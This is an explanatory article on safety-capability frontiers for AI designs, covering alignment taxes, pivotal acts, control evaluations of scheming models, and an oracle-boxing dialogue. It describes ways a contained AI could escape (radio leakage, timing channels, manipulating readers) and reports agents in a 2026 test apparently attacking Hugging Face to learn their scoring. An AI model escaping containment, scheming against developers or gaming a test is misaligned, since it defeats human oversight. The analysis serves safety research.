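# Safety-capability frontiers: comparing AI designs for high-stakes tasks

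## What a safety-capability frontier is

In AI safety, a safety-capability frontier is the set of AI designs that no other available design beats at a given task. One design beats another if it is at least as safe and at least as useful, and better on one of the two. The idea comes from economics and engineering, where people have long had to choose between options with different strengths, such as higher profits or lower emissions from a factory, or a more potent drug or one with fewer side effects. With AI, the two quantities are how much valuable work people get out of a system and how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe.

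Safety and capability conflict because much of what makes a system useful also makes it dangerous. A system that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair them or to exploit them. A system that can run a research project for months without supervision could also spend those months on something its owners never wanted. Designers can restrict a system so that it only answers questions, only outputs mathematical proofs, or stops after each step until a person approves the next. Each restriction rules out some ways of doing harm, and most also rule out some useful work. Critics of a restricted design therefore tend to complain either that it is still too dangerous or that it is too weak to matter.

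### What the frontier compares

Despite its usual name, a safety-capability frontier measures usefulness rather than capability. Capability is what an AI system is able to do, whether or not its design lets it. Usefulness is the work people get from the system on a given task under its design's restrictions. If a designer restricts a very capable model to outputting only "yes" or "no", the model loses most of its usefulness but is still just as capable.

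Catastrophic risk is the probability that building or using the system causes harm on the scale of a civilisation or worse. Building is included because a dangerous system could do its damage during training or testing. Ordinary accidents do not count. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly excludes a self-driving car crash from "severe harm", because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes.

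Suppose a design x has catastrophic risk r(x) and usefulness u(x). Then x dominates y if r(x) ≤ r(y) and u(x) ≥ u(y), and at least one of these inequalities is strict. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) defines dominance this way for any number of objectives, and calls the set of results from undominated options the Pareto front. The definition is useful because people can apply it before they agree on how much risk a given amount of work is worth. Whatever they decide, choosing a dominated design is a mistake if one that dominates it is available.

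Two tasks recur in arguments about AI designs because much would depend on doing them well. One is alignment research, which studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The other is a pivotal act, an action by one actor that ends the period in which anyone could cause a catastrophe with advanced AI.

A safety-capability frontier is specific to a task and a date. A program that outputs only proofs may be very useful to a mathematician but useless to a diplomat, so how it compares with other designs depends on the task. The frontier changes over time because it includes only available designs, and researchers keep inventing new ones. The position of an existing design can also change, since a restriction that safely contains a weak model may fail on a stronger one.

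### Five invented designs

The table below compares five AI designs for a research project, using invented numbers. The second column gives each design's catastrophic risk, and the third gives the most work that people could ever get from it on the project, in arbitrary units of research. The last four columns give scores, which are explained below.

| Design | Risk | Research | Score at rate 0.05 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 3 |
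|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.195 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | 2% | 3 | 2.9 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| C | 3% | 2 | 1.85 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| D | 5% | 10 | 9.75 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| E | 20% | 11 | 10 | −9 | −29 | −49 |

B dominates C because it carries less risk (2% against 3%) and yields more research (3 units against 2). Anyone who cares only about risk and research would therefore choose B over C. Among A, B, D and E, a design that yields more research also carries more risk, so these four make up the frontier.

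To choose among those four, a developer needs a further rule. A natural one is a fixed exchange rate, where each percentage point of risk cancels out λ units of research. The score of a design is u − λr, with r in percentage points, and the developer builds the design with the highest score. At a rate of 0.05 that design is E, and at a rate of 1 it is D. At a rate of 2, A and D tie. At a rate of 3, A scores highest, but its score is negative, so a developer who weighs risk that heavily would do better to build none of the five.

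B does not win at any rate. B beats A only if 3 − 2λ exceeds 0.2 − 0.1λ, which requires a rate below about 1.47. B beats D only if 3 − 2λ exceeds 10 − 5λ, which requires a rate above about 2.33. No rate satisfies both conditions. On a graph of research against risk, the straight line from A to D passes through 4 units at a risk of 2%. B offers only 3 units at that risk, so it sits in a dent in the frontier. Emmerich and Deutz show that this can happen whenever a frontier has a dent. Optimizing a weighted sum of the objectives always gives a point on the frontier, but some points on the frontier can't be reached with any weights. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for estimating and regulating AI risk, includes the same warning about its own frontier.

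A developer who needs 3 units, or who is unwilling to run a 5% risk on any system, has good reason to prefer B, even though drawing lots between A and D can give a better average. With a 39% chance of building D, the developer would face an average risk of 2% and get an average of 4 units, which is better than B. But the developer would end up with only one of the two systems. There is a 61% chance that it would be A, which provides only 0.2 units, and a 39% chance that it would be D, which carries a 5% risk.

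A risk cap expresses that second attitude. The developer rules out every design above a certain level of risk and builds the most useful one that remains. Under a cap of 2%, only A and B remain, so the developer builds B. Emmerich and Deutz treat this as a general method, in which one objective becomes a constraint, and they note that people find it hard to choose sensible limits when they do not know where the frontier lies. For example, a developer who fixed the cap before seeing the invented designs could easily regret it. Raising the cap from 2% to 4% gains nothing, since it admits only C. Raising it from 4% to 5% increases the research from 3 units to 10. Raising it from 5% to 20% adds only one more unit, with fifteen more percentage points of risk.

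People also set caps according to what they expect to happen otherwise. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful system that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A cap that high would admit all five designs. It makes sense only because he thinks the present course will almost certainly kill everyone. He also makes a claim about the shape of the frontier: nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting away from near-certain disaster, and anyone who managed that could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

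Finally, suppose that the project is worthless unless it delivers 8 units of research. Only D and E can deliver that much, and neither meets the 2% cap, since the safer of the two carries a 5% risk. The developer can give up the project, raise the cap or look for a new design. The minimum also changes which designs dominate which. A and B are now equally useless because both fall short, but A carries a twentieth of B's risk. A therefore dominates B, which was on the frontier when every unit counted. Much of the disagreement about safe AI designs is about where this minimum lies for alignment research or for a pivotal act.

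### Dials, taxes and ceilings

Real designs usually fall along a continuous range rather than at five separate points. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes many safety measures as dials that run from "more safe but less capable" to "less safe but more capable." He gives four examples.

- *Testing.* A company that tests a system for longer before release will catch more problems, but it spends staff, money and computing power that could have gone into the next system.
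- *Human approval.* If people insist on understanding each plan before the system carries it out, the work goes more slowly, and plans that no human can understand are off the table.
- *Resources.* Unfiltered internet access, money and extra computers let a system achieve more, and they also let a failure grow more quickly into one that nobody can reverse.
- *Norm-following.* A system that keeps very cautiously to laws and customs will avoid some harmful actions, and will also pass up some actions that would have been very good.

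Some design changes improve both safety and capability. As Byrnes points out, testing does this up to a point, because developers learn how their system is doing. A developer who tests less than that has a dominated design, and more testing would make it both safer and more capable. The trade-off starts only beyond that point. The frontier is the outer edge of the combinations of safety and capability that developers can reach by varying all their design choices together.

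Byrnes wrote partly in answer to people who dismissed a proposal as soon as they found such a dial in it. He considers dials a serious problem, because ambitious or desperate people will be tempted to turn them toward more capability and less safety. But he also thinks dials are inevitable, so a proposal can't be faulted just for having one and should instead be judged by how much capability is lost at the safe setting.

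That cost is usually called the alignment tax: the extra resources a safe system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe system that does the same work. If an unsafe system needs 100 hours for a job and a safe one needs 120, the tax is 20%. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) reports finding no mathematical definition of the term, although researchers use it constantly. Some measure the tax in money or time, and others in points lost on a test. On Byrnes's scale, it runs from 0%, where safety requires no sacrifice, to infinity, where people know how to build an unsafe system for the job but not a safe one.

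An infinite tax goes with a capability ceiling, a level of work that a safe design cannot pass however much time, money or computing power it is given. A high tax and a low ceiling are quite different problems. The invented designs had ceilings: A could never deliver more than 0.2 units. If 0.2 units were instead A's yearly output, forty copies working for a year could deliver the 8 units that the project needs. If each copy carried an independent 0.1% risk, the forty together would carry a risk of about 3.9%, which is lower than D's. The developer would pay heavily for so many copies, but the job would get done. (The sum also assumes that forty copies do forty times the work of one, which is doubtful for research, and that their failures have nothing to do with one another, which is doubtful for copies of the same program.)

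Byrnes therefore asks two questions about any proposal that has a dial. The first is whether the alignment tax is infinite, meaning that an unsafe AI could devise and carry out plans that the safe one could not manage even with extra time, money and computing power. The second is whether, if so, the safe AI is too limited even to do superhuman safety research. He would reject a proposal if both answers are yes. If only the first is yes, the design may still be worth having, because people could use the safe AI to work out how to build a better one without the same limit. If the tax is finite, he sees no threshold it has to meet, but a lower tax is better because more developers will be willing to accept it.

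Alignment research comes up so often in this debate because of the second question. A design capable enough to do alignment research can in principle help produce its own successor. If a design can do neither alignment research nor a pivotal act, the world remains about as exposed to other people's AI as it was before, however safe the design is.

Neither the tax nor the ceiling is fixed. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) measures the tax as the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability, and treats it as varying with how powerful a technology has become. Some problems stay solved, as when engineers keep using an error-correcting code with little extra work, while others, like computer security, need new work each time the technology advances. He expects most technologies to involve a mixture of the two, with the tax peaking at some intermediate level of power,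 when systems are already dangerous and researchers are still learning how to make them safe. An estimate of the tax from today's models may therefore be a poor predictor of the tax at the point where it matters most.

The safety tax worth paying also differs from task to task. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) gives an example in which making the most dangerous 0.1% of an AI system's actions a hundred times as expensive raises the total cost by only about 10%. This works if people can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, or can arrange the work so that the danger stays in a few places. Gooen expects that they can, but concedes that the argument fails if the risk is spread thinly across all actions. The saving may be smaller for high-stakes tasks. An alignment research project, for example, could consist largely of the sensitive actions that he would reserve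 for expensive systems, and it would then bear the higher cost in full.

### Moving along the frontier and moving it

There are two ways to make AI safer in this picture. A developer can move along the frontier by switching from D to B, which means less research but also less risk. Or researchers can move the frontier by finding a new design. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes the first way as a bigger safety budget and the second as better safety technology.

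Shah and colleagues give Google DeepMind's general advice for design choices that trade safety against performance, which is to expand the Pareto frontier, typically by improving the performance of a safe design. Improving the safety of a design that already performs well would also expand the frontier, and most of their other research aims to do this. In the invented example, the first approach might raise B from 3 units of research to 9 at the same 2% risk. A project that needs 8 units would then no longer require a 5% risk. B would also no longer sit in a dent, and developers with any exchange rate between about 0.33 and 4.6 would now choose it. The second approach might cut D's risk from 5% to 2% while keeping its 10 units, and the new D would then dominate both the old D and B.

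Sometimes a single change improves both safety and performance. Shah and colleagues cite models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems and lets people check the reasoning. The researchers warn that this may not last, since future systems might work faster if their reasoning didn't have to be legible to humans. They see a similar tension in training, where limiting how widely a system explores makes it less likely to discover specification gaming (scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want), but also less likely to find creative solutions the designers would have welcomed.

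Pursuing safety and capability together does not guarantee that the frontier will move. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training language-model agents for safety and helpfulness together only reached another point on the same line, along which more helpfulness meant less safety. There may also be limits that no research can shift. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), Mattsson, Berker and colleagues prove that an AI faces an unavoidable trade-off when it gives a defender public advice that the attacker can also read.

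A bigger safety budget produces the most safety only if the developer uses it on the measures that reduce risk most per unit of budget. Redwood Research points out that a company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff has a reason to adopt whatever measures satisfy them, which may not be the most efficient ones. Such a company could give up a lot of usefulness and still end up with a dominated design like C.

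Shah and colleagues note that safety is itself part of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent, so they use "performance" to mean a narrower quantity that competes with safety in the case at hand, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability. If an analyst measures usefulness as a system's total benefit minus expected harm, and then weighs the result against risk, the analyst counts the harm twice. Redwood Research offers several pairs of definitions that avoid this. One defines usefulness as the developer's speed of progress compared with what it would be if the developer ignored the risk from its own AI, so a safety measure might, for example, slow progress by 20%. Another measures both axes as probabilities, with safety as the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe and usefulness as the chance that other people cause none.

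With that last pair, the exchange rate depends on facts rather than preferences. If each unit of research in the invented example lowered the risk from other people's AI by one percentage point, the right rate would be 1. D would then lower the total risk by 5 points, and E would raise it by 9. The comparison therefore depends on how much a unit of research actually lowers that risk, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk of the designs.

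### Why the risk is hard to measure

Shah and colleagues recommend measuring trade-offs in a setting as close to the real deployment as possible. This is practical for usefulness, because a developer can give two designs the same realistic tasks, count what each completes and record how long it takes. A developer can't measure catastrophic risk with a similar count. With most technologies, people release a product in stages, watch for harm and then correct it, but that method fails when even one occurrence of the harm is too many. Shah and colleagues compare this situation to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use theoretical analysis to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

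Even a developer willing to learn by trial would need many trials, and a pivotal act by its nature happens only once. Showing with 95% confidence that a design's risk is no more than 2% per use would take about 150 uses without a catastrophe. Showing that it is no more than 0.1% would take about 3,000. If the risk really were 2%, 150 uses would cause three catastrophes on average.

Researchers measure substitutes instead. In a control evaluation, as Shah and colleagues describe it, testers prompt or retrain a model to try to cause a harmless stand-in for the real damage, and they record how often it gets past the safeguards. This measures how well the safeguards hold against a hostile model, but not how likely the model is to be hostile. Another of Redwood Research's definitions, used in its own experiments, also leaves out that likelihood. It makes safety depend on the probability of catastrophe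 given that the model is scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. *Friend or Foe* (2025) does something similar in a mathematical model of delegation to an AI whose alignment is unknown. In part of one example, the AI recommends treatment for a share q of patients, who need the treatment if the AI is aligned and don't need it if the AI is misaligned. Raising q therefore increases the benefit in the first case and the harm in the second by the same amount.

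To estimate catastrophic risk from such results, someone has to supply the missing probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that tests suggest a scheming model would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time. A person who puts the chance of scheming at 20% gets a risk of 2%, and a person who puts it at 50% gets 5%. That is the difference between the risks of B and D in the table, even though both people are looking at the same system and the same tests. Cotton-Barratt makes the general point that when people have little idea how hard a safety problem is, reaching a very low risk takes far more investment than reaching a moderate one.

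This problem is most serious for legal caps. Redwood Research grants that a law limiting the risk of AI takeover each company could impose per year would give companies a reason to choose efficiently. But it expects companies to run risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, which no regulator would knowingly permit. If official assessments still came out below the cap, they would most likely be wrong.

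Dominance is less fragile because it needs only a ranking. If a developer adds a human check that cannot itself cause harm and doesn't reduce D's research output, the new version is at least as good as the old one, whether D's true risk is 5% or 50%. This reasoning works well for two versions of the same system. To compare D with a system built on quite different principles, such as one that can only prove theorems, people have to estimate each system's risk from an argument about how it works.

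## How much capability a high-stakes task needs

A safe AI design is useful for a high-stakes task only if it is capable enough to do it. In September 2021, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how capable an AI must be to protect the world from other AI. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one point as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts. His remarks about which tasks to give an AI still form a connected argument, which implies that most safe designs are too weak to provide that protection.

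### The argument against weak systems

The argument has three premises.

1. *Others will soon be able to destroy the world with AI.* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems that people can. Yudkowsky expects that, even in the best case, only a few actors will have it for between three months and two years. After that, too many people will have systems that would destroy the world if someone ran them with enough computing power.
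2. *Only a powerful act prevents this.* A careful developer can keep its own system weak, but that does not stop anyone else. Somebody has to use the early period to carry out a pivotal act.
3. *No weak system can perform such an act.* If the act did not need superhuman AI, people could do it today, and Yudkowsky knows of nothing they could do.

He concludes that developers should look for the least dangerous act that would be enough and align an AI well enough to carry it out without killing everybody.

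His usual example is an AI that builds self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules and uses them to melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He chose it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act takes, not to recommend it. He has another act in mind for which an AI would be easier to align, but he does not name it because it is also far outside what is politically acceptable. Readers therefore know which acts he considers too weak but not which one he considers just strong enough, which makes the third premise hard to check.

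Ngo suggested an AI that only writes a short, high-level plan for people to carry out. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is safe but useless. He argued that if a plan would work, there must be a reason nobody has thought of it already. Finding it must have taken a lot of accurate reasoning about the world, and an AI that can reason that well is dangerous if it is aiming at anything slightly different from what people want.

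This reasoning assumes that intelligence is all people lack, but they may also lack time, numbers or agreement. Suppose that a thousand experts could secure the world's most important software in a century. An AI no smarter than they are could do it in a year by running as a hundred thousand copies, though that many copies might be dangerous together even if one is not. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could not think of anything decisive to do with an AI barely smarter than a human, apart from having it build an aligned AI. His failure to think of another such act is evidence that none exists, but not proof.

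### Ranking tasks by danger

Yudkowsky does not list tasks in one place, but his remarks put five of them in order, from the least dangerous to the most.

| Task | What the AI has to think about | Yudkowsky's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Formal statements, whose proofs a program can check | Plausibly possible at a superhuman level without an agentic system |
| Analysing data that others collected | What in the real world caused the observations | More dangerous than mathematics, maybe less than active science |
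| Running experiments | Which actions would produce informative results | More dangerous again, because it involves planning |
| Engineering nanosystems | How to bring about complicated physical results | Lethally dangerous, but the level at which he would hope to stop |
| Solving alignment | How to write AI code, and how human minds work | More dangerous still |

The danger depends on the kind of thinking the task requires. According to Yudkowsky, science differs from theorem-proving in three ways. People have to understand and judge the results, because no program can check them. The AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. If it also designs experiments, it has to search for actions based on their consequences, which is close to what it would do to pursue a goal of its own.

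Ngo was surprised that Yudkowsky ranked alignment at the dangerous end, since Ngo had proposed a breakthrough in alignment research as the pivotal act. He called the disagreement a crux, meaning that his wider view depends on it. Yudkowsky argues that an AI people could trust to build an aligned successor would already have to be aligned. But his ranking is for the whole job of solving alignment. An AI that checks researchers' proofs or analyses their experimental results also contributes, and that work belongs near the top of the table. The ranking doesn't settle how much such contributions could achieve together.

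Choosing the least dangerous sufficient act is one application of the minimality principle. Under this principle, the first people to build very powerful AI should use no more of any dangerous ingredient than the job requires, because at that level a slightly more powerful system is slightly more dangerous. They should judge a plan by the thinking it requires of the AI rather than by how alarming its physical actions are. By that standard, melting the world's GPUs could be more cautious than asking an AI for a complete theory of alignment.

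The principle also applies inside the system. Developers might routinely let an AI search for strategies within one field, but make it ask permission before searching across every field at once. Yudkowsky expects the first workable solution, if there is one, to be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that the job does not require. The other 2% would be letting it think about a dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills people. He also mentions limiting how much the AI can keep in view at once, and raising the limit slowly until it can just do the job. He does not think these tactics together make the problem safe. As he recalled, one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) also worked on passages of about 4,000, so a limit set in training may not hold afterwards.

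### Red cars and blue cars

The ranking would matter less if an AI built for one task learned nothing useful for the others. Yudkowsky expects an AI that is good enough at a hard, useful task to have most of what it needs for dangerous tasks, because both draw on the same general ways of solving problems. He compares it to a system trained to drive red cars very well, which would also know how to drive blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse, but it would still have the skill.

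He supports this with examples from evolution and AI. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping stone tools and outwitting other people, yet those same brains later let people build nuclear power plants. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training for each domain. But GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, handled many kinds of task with a simpler design than even Yudkowsky had predicted.

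A system can have an ability without using it, so the argument needs a further step. Yudkowsky argues that a plan that reliably brings about a difficult result has to cope with whatever gets in the way. Soares, in his notes on the debate, compares such a plan to a laser that must refocus in fog and find its way around mirrors to hit a distant target. On this view, people's attempts to shut the system down or change its aim are further obstacles. Its developers want it to overcome every obstacle except these, which Soares considers a very unnatural thing to ask for.

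Ngo tried to separate planning from danger by imagining an AI that only works out the best plan for a hypothetical situation. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it. But somebody could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, and its plans would then be as dangerous as those of an AI with goals. Ngo also asked whether training could yield a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines could work out how to kill its operators in 1% of its time.

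The car comparison supports the claim about ability better than the claim about use. If a planner is one line of code away from acting on its own, its owners have to worry about theft and carelessness, but they can also try to stop anyone from adding the line. The comparison also assumes that scientific research and taking over the world are as alike as driving a red car and driving a blue one, which Ngo doubts. Yudkowsky says he does not know how to convey the deeper reasons for the likeness, and that people might need to work through many exercises to see it.

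His claim is about what the first successful methods will produce by default, when developers are short of time. He doesn't claim that the abilities are impossible to separate, and he thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build almost any kind of mind they liked. He also describes a way he could be wrong, which he counts among the more plausible miracles. An AI might learn to design nanosystems from an enormous number of shallow, memorised patterns, without learning enough to understand the people around it.

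### Great understanding with little agency

Ngo first replies that an AI's abilities depend on what its training rewards. Humans pursue goals over long periods because their ancestors had to survive, compete for status and learn almost everything afresh in each generation. An AI that learns by predicting text or answering questions faces none of these pressures, so it might understand the world much better than people do while being far less agentic. For example, Ngo says an AI trained to carry out scientific experiments lasting hours or days might reason brilliantly over that time but lose track of its work after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded a longer memory.

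Yudkowsky warned that people who don't know how intelligence works will imagine its parts to be more separate than they are. Ngo answered that they may also lump together things that are separate. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

Later that month, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why chimpanzees are so much worse at science than humans. Ngo thought chimpanzees have fairly general minds, and he attributed much of the gap to evolution not having directed those minds towards learning from a culture. He expected an AI that has only learned to answer questions to be bad at influencing the world for a similar reason. Beth Barnes, another participant, was not convinced, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than living among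 chimpanzees and doing science.

Ngo's second reply is that evolution did very little to make human brains good at science and a great deal to make them good at gaining power. Building an AI that matches Einstein at science should therefore be easier than building one that matches him at taking over the world, and people could use the first AI to work on alignment before anyone builds the second. Yudkowsky accepted this in a broad sense, but said that Ngo would overestimate how far he could push an AI's scientific ability before the ability to take over came with it.

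Both men care mainly about the first AI that can do some task X, and they disagree about how agentic it will be. The answer may depend on X, and it matters most when X is a pivotal task. The first AI able to do X may not be very agentic, so pointing out that a highly intelligent and highly agentic AI would be dangerous at any task does not resolve the disagreement.

Ngo and Yudkowsky nearly agree about some tasks. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many types of science while still a long way from general intelligence. In the comments on Ngo's document, neither disputes that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world is in danger. Yudkowsky objected only to extending this to nanomachinery, and thought it no coincidence that the harder task was the one that could lead to a pivotal act. They therefore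 disagree about whether any task is both useful enough and achievable early enough.

A high-stakes task may not need the same level of agency throughout. In the later dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, MacDermott argues that a system can choose actions for their consequences in some respects and not in others. The other speaker replies that an AI general enough to do research would have to be closer to a planner. This narrows the dispute to whether research needs planning everywhere or only in places developers can watch.

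### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Ngo suggested two other possible pivotal acts. AI could help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. Or it could produce arguments and demonstrations strong enough to persuade world leaders to hold AI back. Yudkowsky thought that monitoring at the required level was politically impossible, and that AI would contribute little to the plan. Persuasion on that scale seemed to him to be superhuman manipulation, which he considers just about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

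Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects to the idea that one actor should do the whole job. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguishes the result that makes humanity safer from the way it comes about. His example of such a result is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on everybody, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each built a part.

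Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act by a single actor would be enough, but he draws the opposite lesson. A laboratory that plans to destroy everyone else's chips frightens other laboratories, which then hurry to beat it. It also has to hire people willing to break laws and cross borders for what they consider the greater good, and its own managers would have reason to fear them. A process can instead go step by step, without changing the whole world at once. Critch admits that this requires a lot of coordination, and he does not predict that it will succeed.

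Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter doubted that anyone could secure the part that detects rogue AI, since it would have to be large, complex, and constantly updated. These are good objections to the immune system, which Critch had used only as an illustration. They do not show that a single actor would do better, and Yudkowsky has not described the act he prefers, so it can't be scrutinized in the same way.

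A process might also gain time without any advanced AI. Ngo guessed that a ban by the United States and China on AI above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much competent effort as the fight against climate change. Yudkowsky thought that even stopping other countries from becoming leaders in AI would take an effort closer to the First World War, with threats of force against former allies. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, agreed that a ban would be much harder than the ban on chemical weapons, but pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single global supply chain, which relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for its most sophisticated machines. He estimated that the rest of the world would need between two and ten years to replace ASML and its suppliers.

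Yudkowsky found that estimate reasonable and changed his mind somewhat about how much cooperation a lock on chips would require. Such a lock could last longer than the three months to two years in his first premise. But it would not remove the chips people already own, and it would do little if dangerous AI needed only modest computing power.

### When a risky design is worth using

Yudkowsky's first premise is a claim about how much danger there would be if nobody acted. A simple formula shows how much depends on it:

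total risk = r + (1 − r)(1 − s)b

Here r is the risk from the design itself, b is the background risk from everyone else's AI, and s is the chance that the design removes the background risk. The design may cause a catastrophe. If it does not, the world still faces the background risk unless the design has removed it. The table applies the formula to three of the invented designs from the previous section, with invented values for s.

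| Choice | r | s | Total risk if b = 30% | Total risk if b = 5% | Worth using if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0% | 0% | 30% | 5% | – |
| A | 0.1% | 1% | 29.8% | 5.05% | 9.1% |
| D | 5% | 60% | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| E | 20% | 65% | 28.4% | 21.4% | 27.8% |

At a background risk of 30%, building D cuts the total risk almost in half. A is fifty times safer than D but hardly changes the total. E is slightly more likely than D to remove the background risk, but it adds so much risk of its own that the total barely falls. At a background risk of 5%, all three designs increase the total risk.

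Setting the total equal to b gives the last column, b = r/(r + s − rs). The safest design is not always the easiest to justify. The background risk must be higher for A to be worth using than for D, because A's benefit is small even relative to its tiny risk.

Yudkowsky puts the background risk close to 100%. At exactly 100%, the total risk would be about 99% with A, 43% with D and 48% with E. E is worse than D at any value of b, so even a background risk this high does not justify choosing E over D.

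Critch's worry about racing means that the background risk, b, may depend on what the developer does. If news of D frightened the developer's rivals into taking more risks, b would have to rise from 30% to about 66% before using D became worse than leaving things as they were. With a less effective design, a much smaller rise would make using it worse.

By the same formula, a series of small measures amounts to a pivotal process only if the measures reduce the background risk. Suppose there are ten, each of which adds a 0.1% risk of its own and removes a fifth of the remaining background risk. Starting from 30%, they would bring the total risk down to about 4.2%, much better than D. If they removed none of the background risk, because someone could still build the fatal system, the total would rise to about 30.7%. Yudkowsky's third premise implies something like the second case, and Critch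 hopes for something like the first.

Waiting is another option. If more research could reduce D's own risk from 5% to 2%, the total risk would fall from 16.4% to 13.8%. Assuming the background risk was still 30% afterwards, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime was below about 3%.

### What later AI systems have shown

Five years later, some of the predictions can be checked. Ngo was right that AI would become very good at mathematics and programming before it could take over the world. But he expected this from systems that were still far from general, and the leading systems are general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is among the best at mathematics. It is also the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A system that can both prove theorems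 and break into computers looks a lot like Yudkowsky's cars. However, the evidence is confounded, because developers train such models on programming and many other subjects as well as mathematics.

The hope for great understanding with little agency has fared worse in practice. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR also investigated a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Ngo's claim that agency depends on training could still be true, since companies deliberately train their models to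 work for long periods. But they have had strong commercial reasons to do so, and a less agentic alternative helps little if nobody builds it.

Yudkowsky suspected that adding more layers to models like GPT-3 would not by itself lead to "GPT-6 which is a true AGI." GPT-6 now exists, and people disagree about whether it is AGI. Its developers also trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successes, so it doesn't show what extra layers alone could have achieved. Yudkowsky also doubted that designing nanosystems was the same kind of problem as predicting how proteins fold. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, and it has not led to molecular factories. That fits his view, but Ngo had not predicted otherwise.

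He forecast less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that could destroy the world if someone scaled it up, and people disagree about whether that period has begun. Ngo thought governments and society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. Nothing on that scale had happened by October 2026, although the United States and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

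## An AI that only proves theorems

Theorem-proving is the safest of the tasks that Yudkowsky ranks by danger, so an AI that does nothing else belongs at the safe end of the frontier. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, published on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and related subjects, is an invented dialogue that ends with such an AI. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics.

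### Closing the channels

Alice, one of the two characters, thinks that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, sounds safe. Bob, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that it is only as safe as its developers' ability to give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else. He also thinks it would achieve less than a "genie", an AI that acts in the world and could use nanotechnology to protect people from other AIs. In his view, it's not worth giving up that ability if the oracle is only 0.01% safer. People could ask the oracle to write the code for a genie, but Bob thinks an oracle that can do that is no easier to build safely than a genie.

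Alice responds by adding restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link to send back answers. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on the currents in the computer's transistors, which the AI might learn to control. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. It could still manipulate the people who read its answers, so she doesn't tell it about people either. Bob thinks it could work out a great deal from its own code. She then cuts each answer to a few bits, each a single yes or no. When an answer arrives also carries information, so she fixes the timing too.

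Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice says she would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that if the AI has the wrong goals, either answer could be a step towards a hostile AI, and nobody could tell. Alice therefore stops asking for advice. In her final design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it from the ZF axioms. A checking program outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker.

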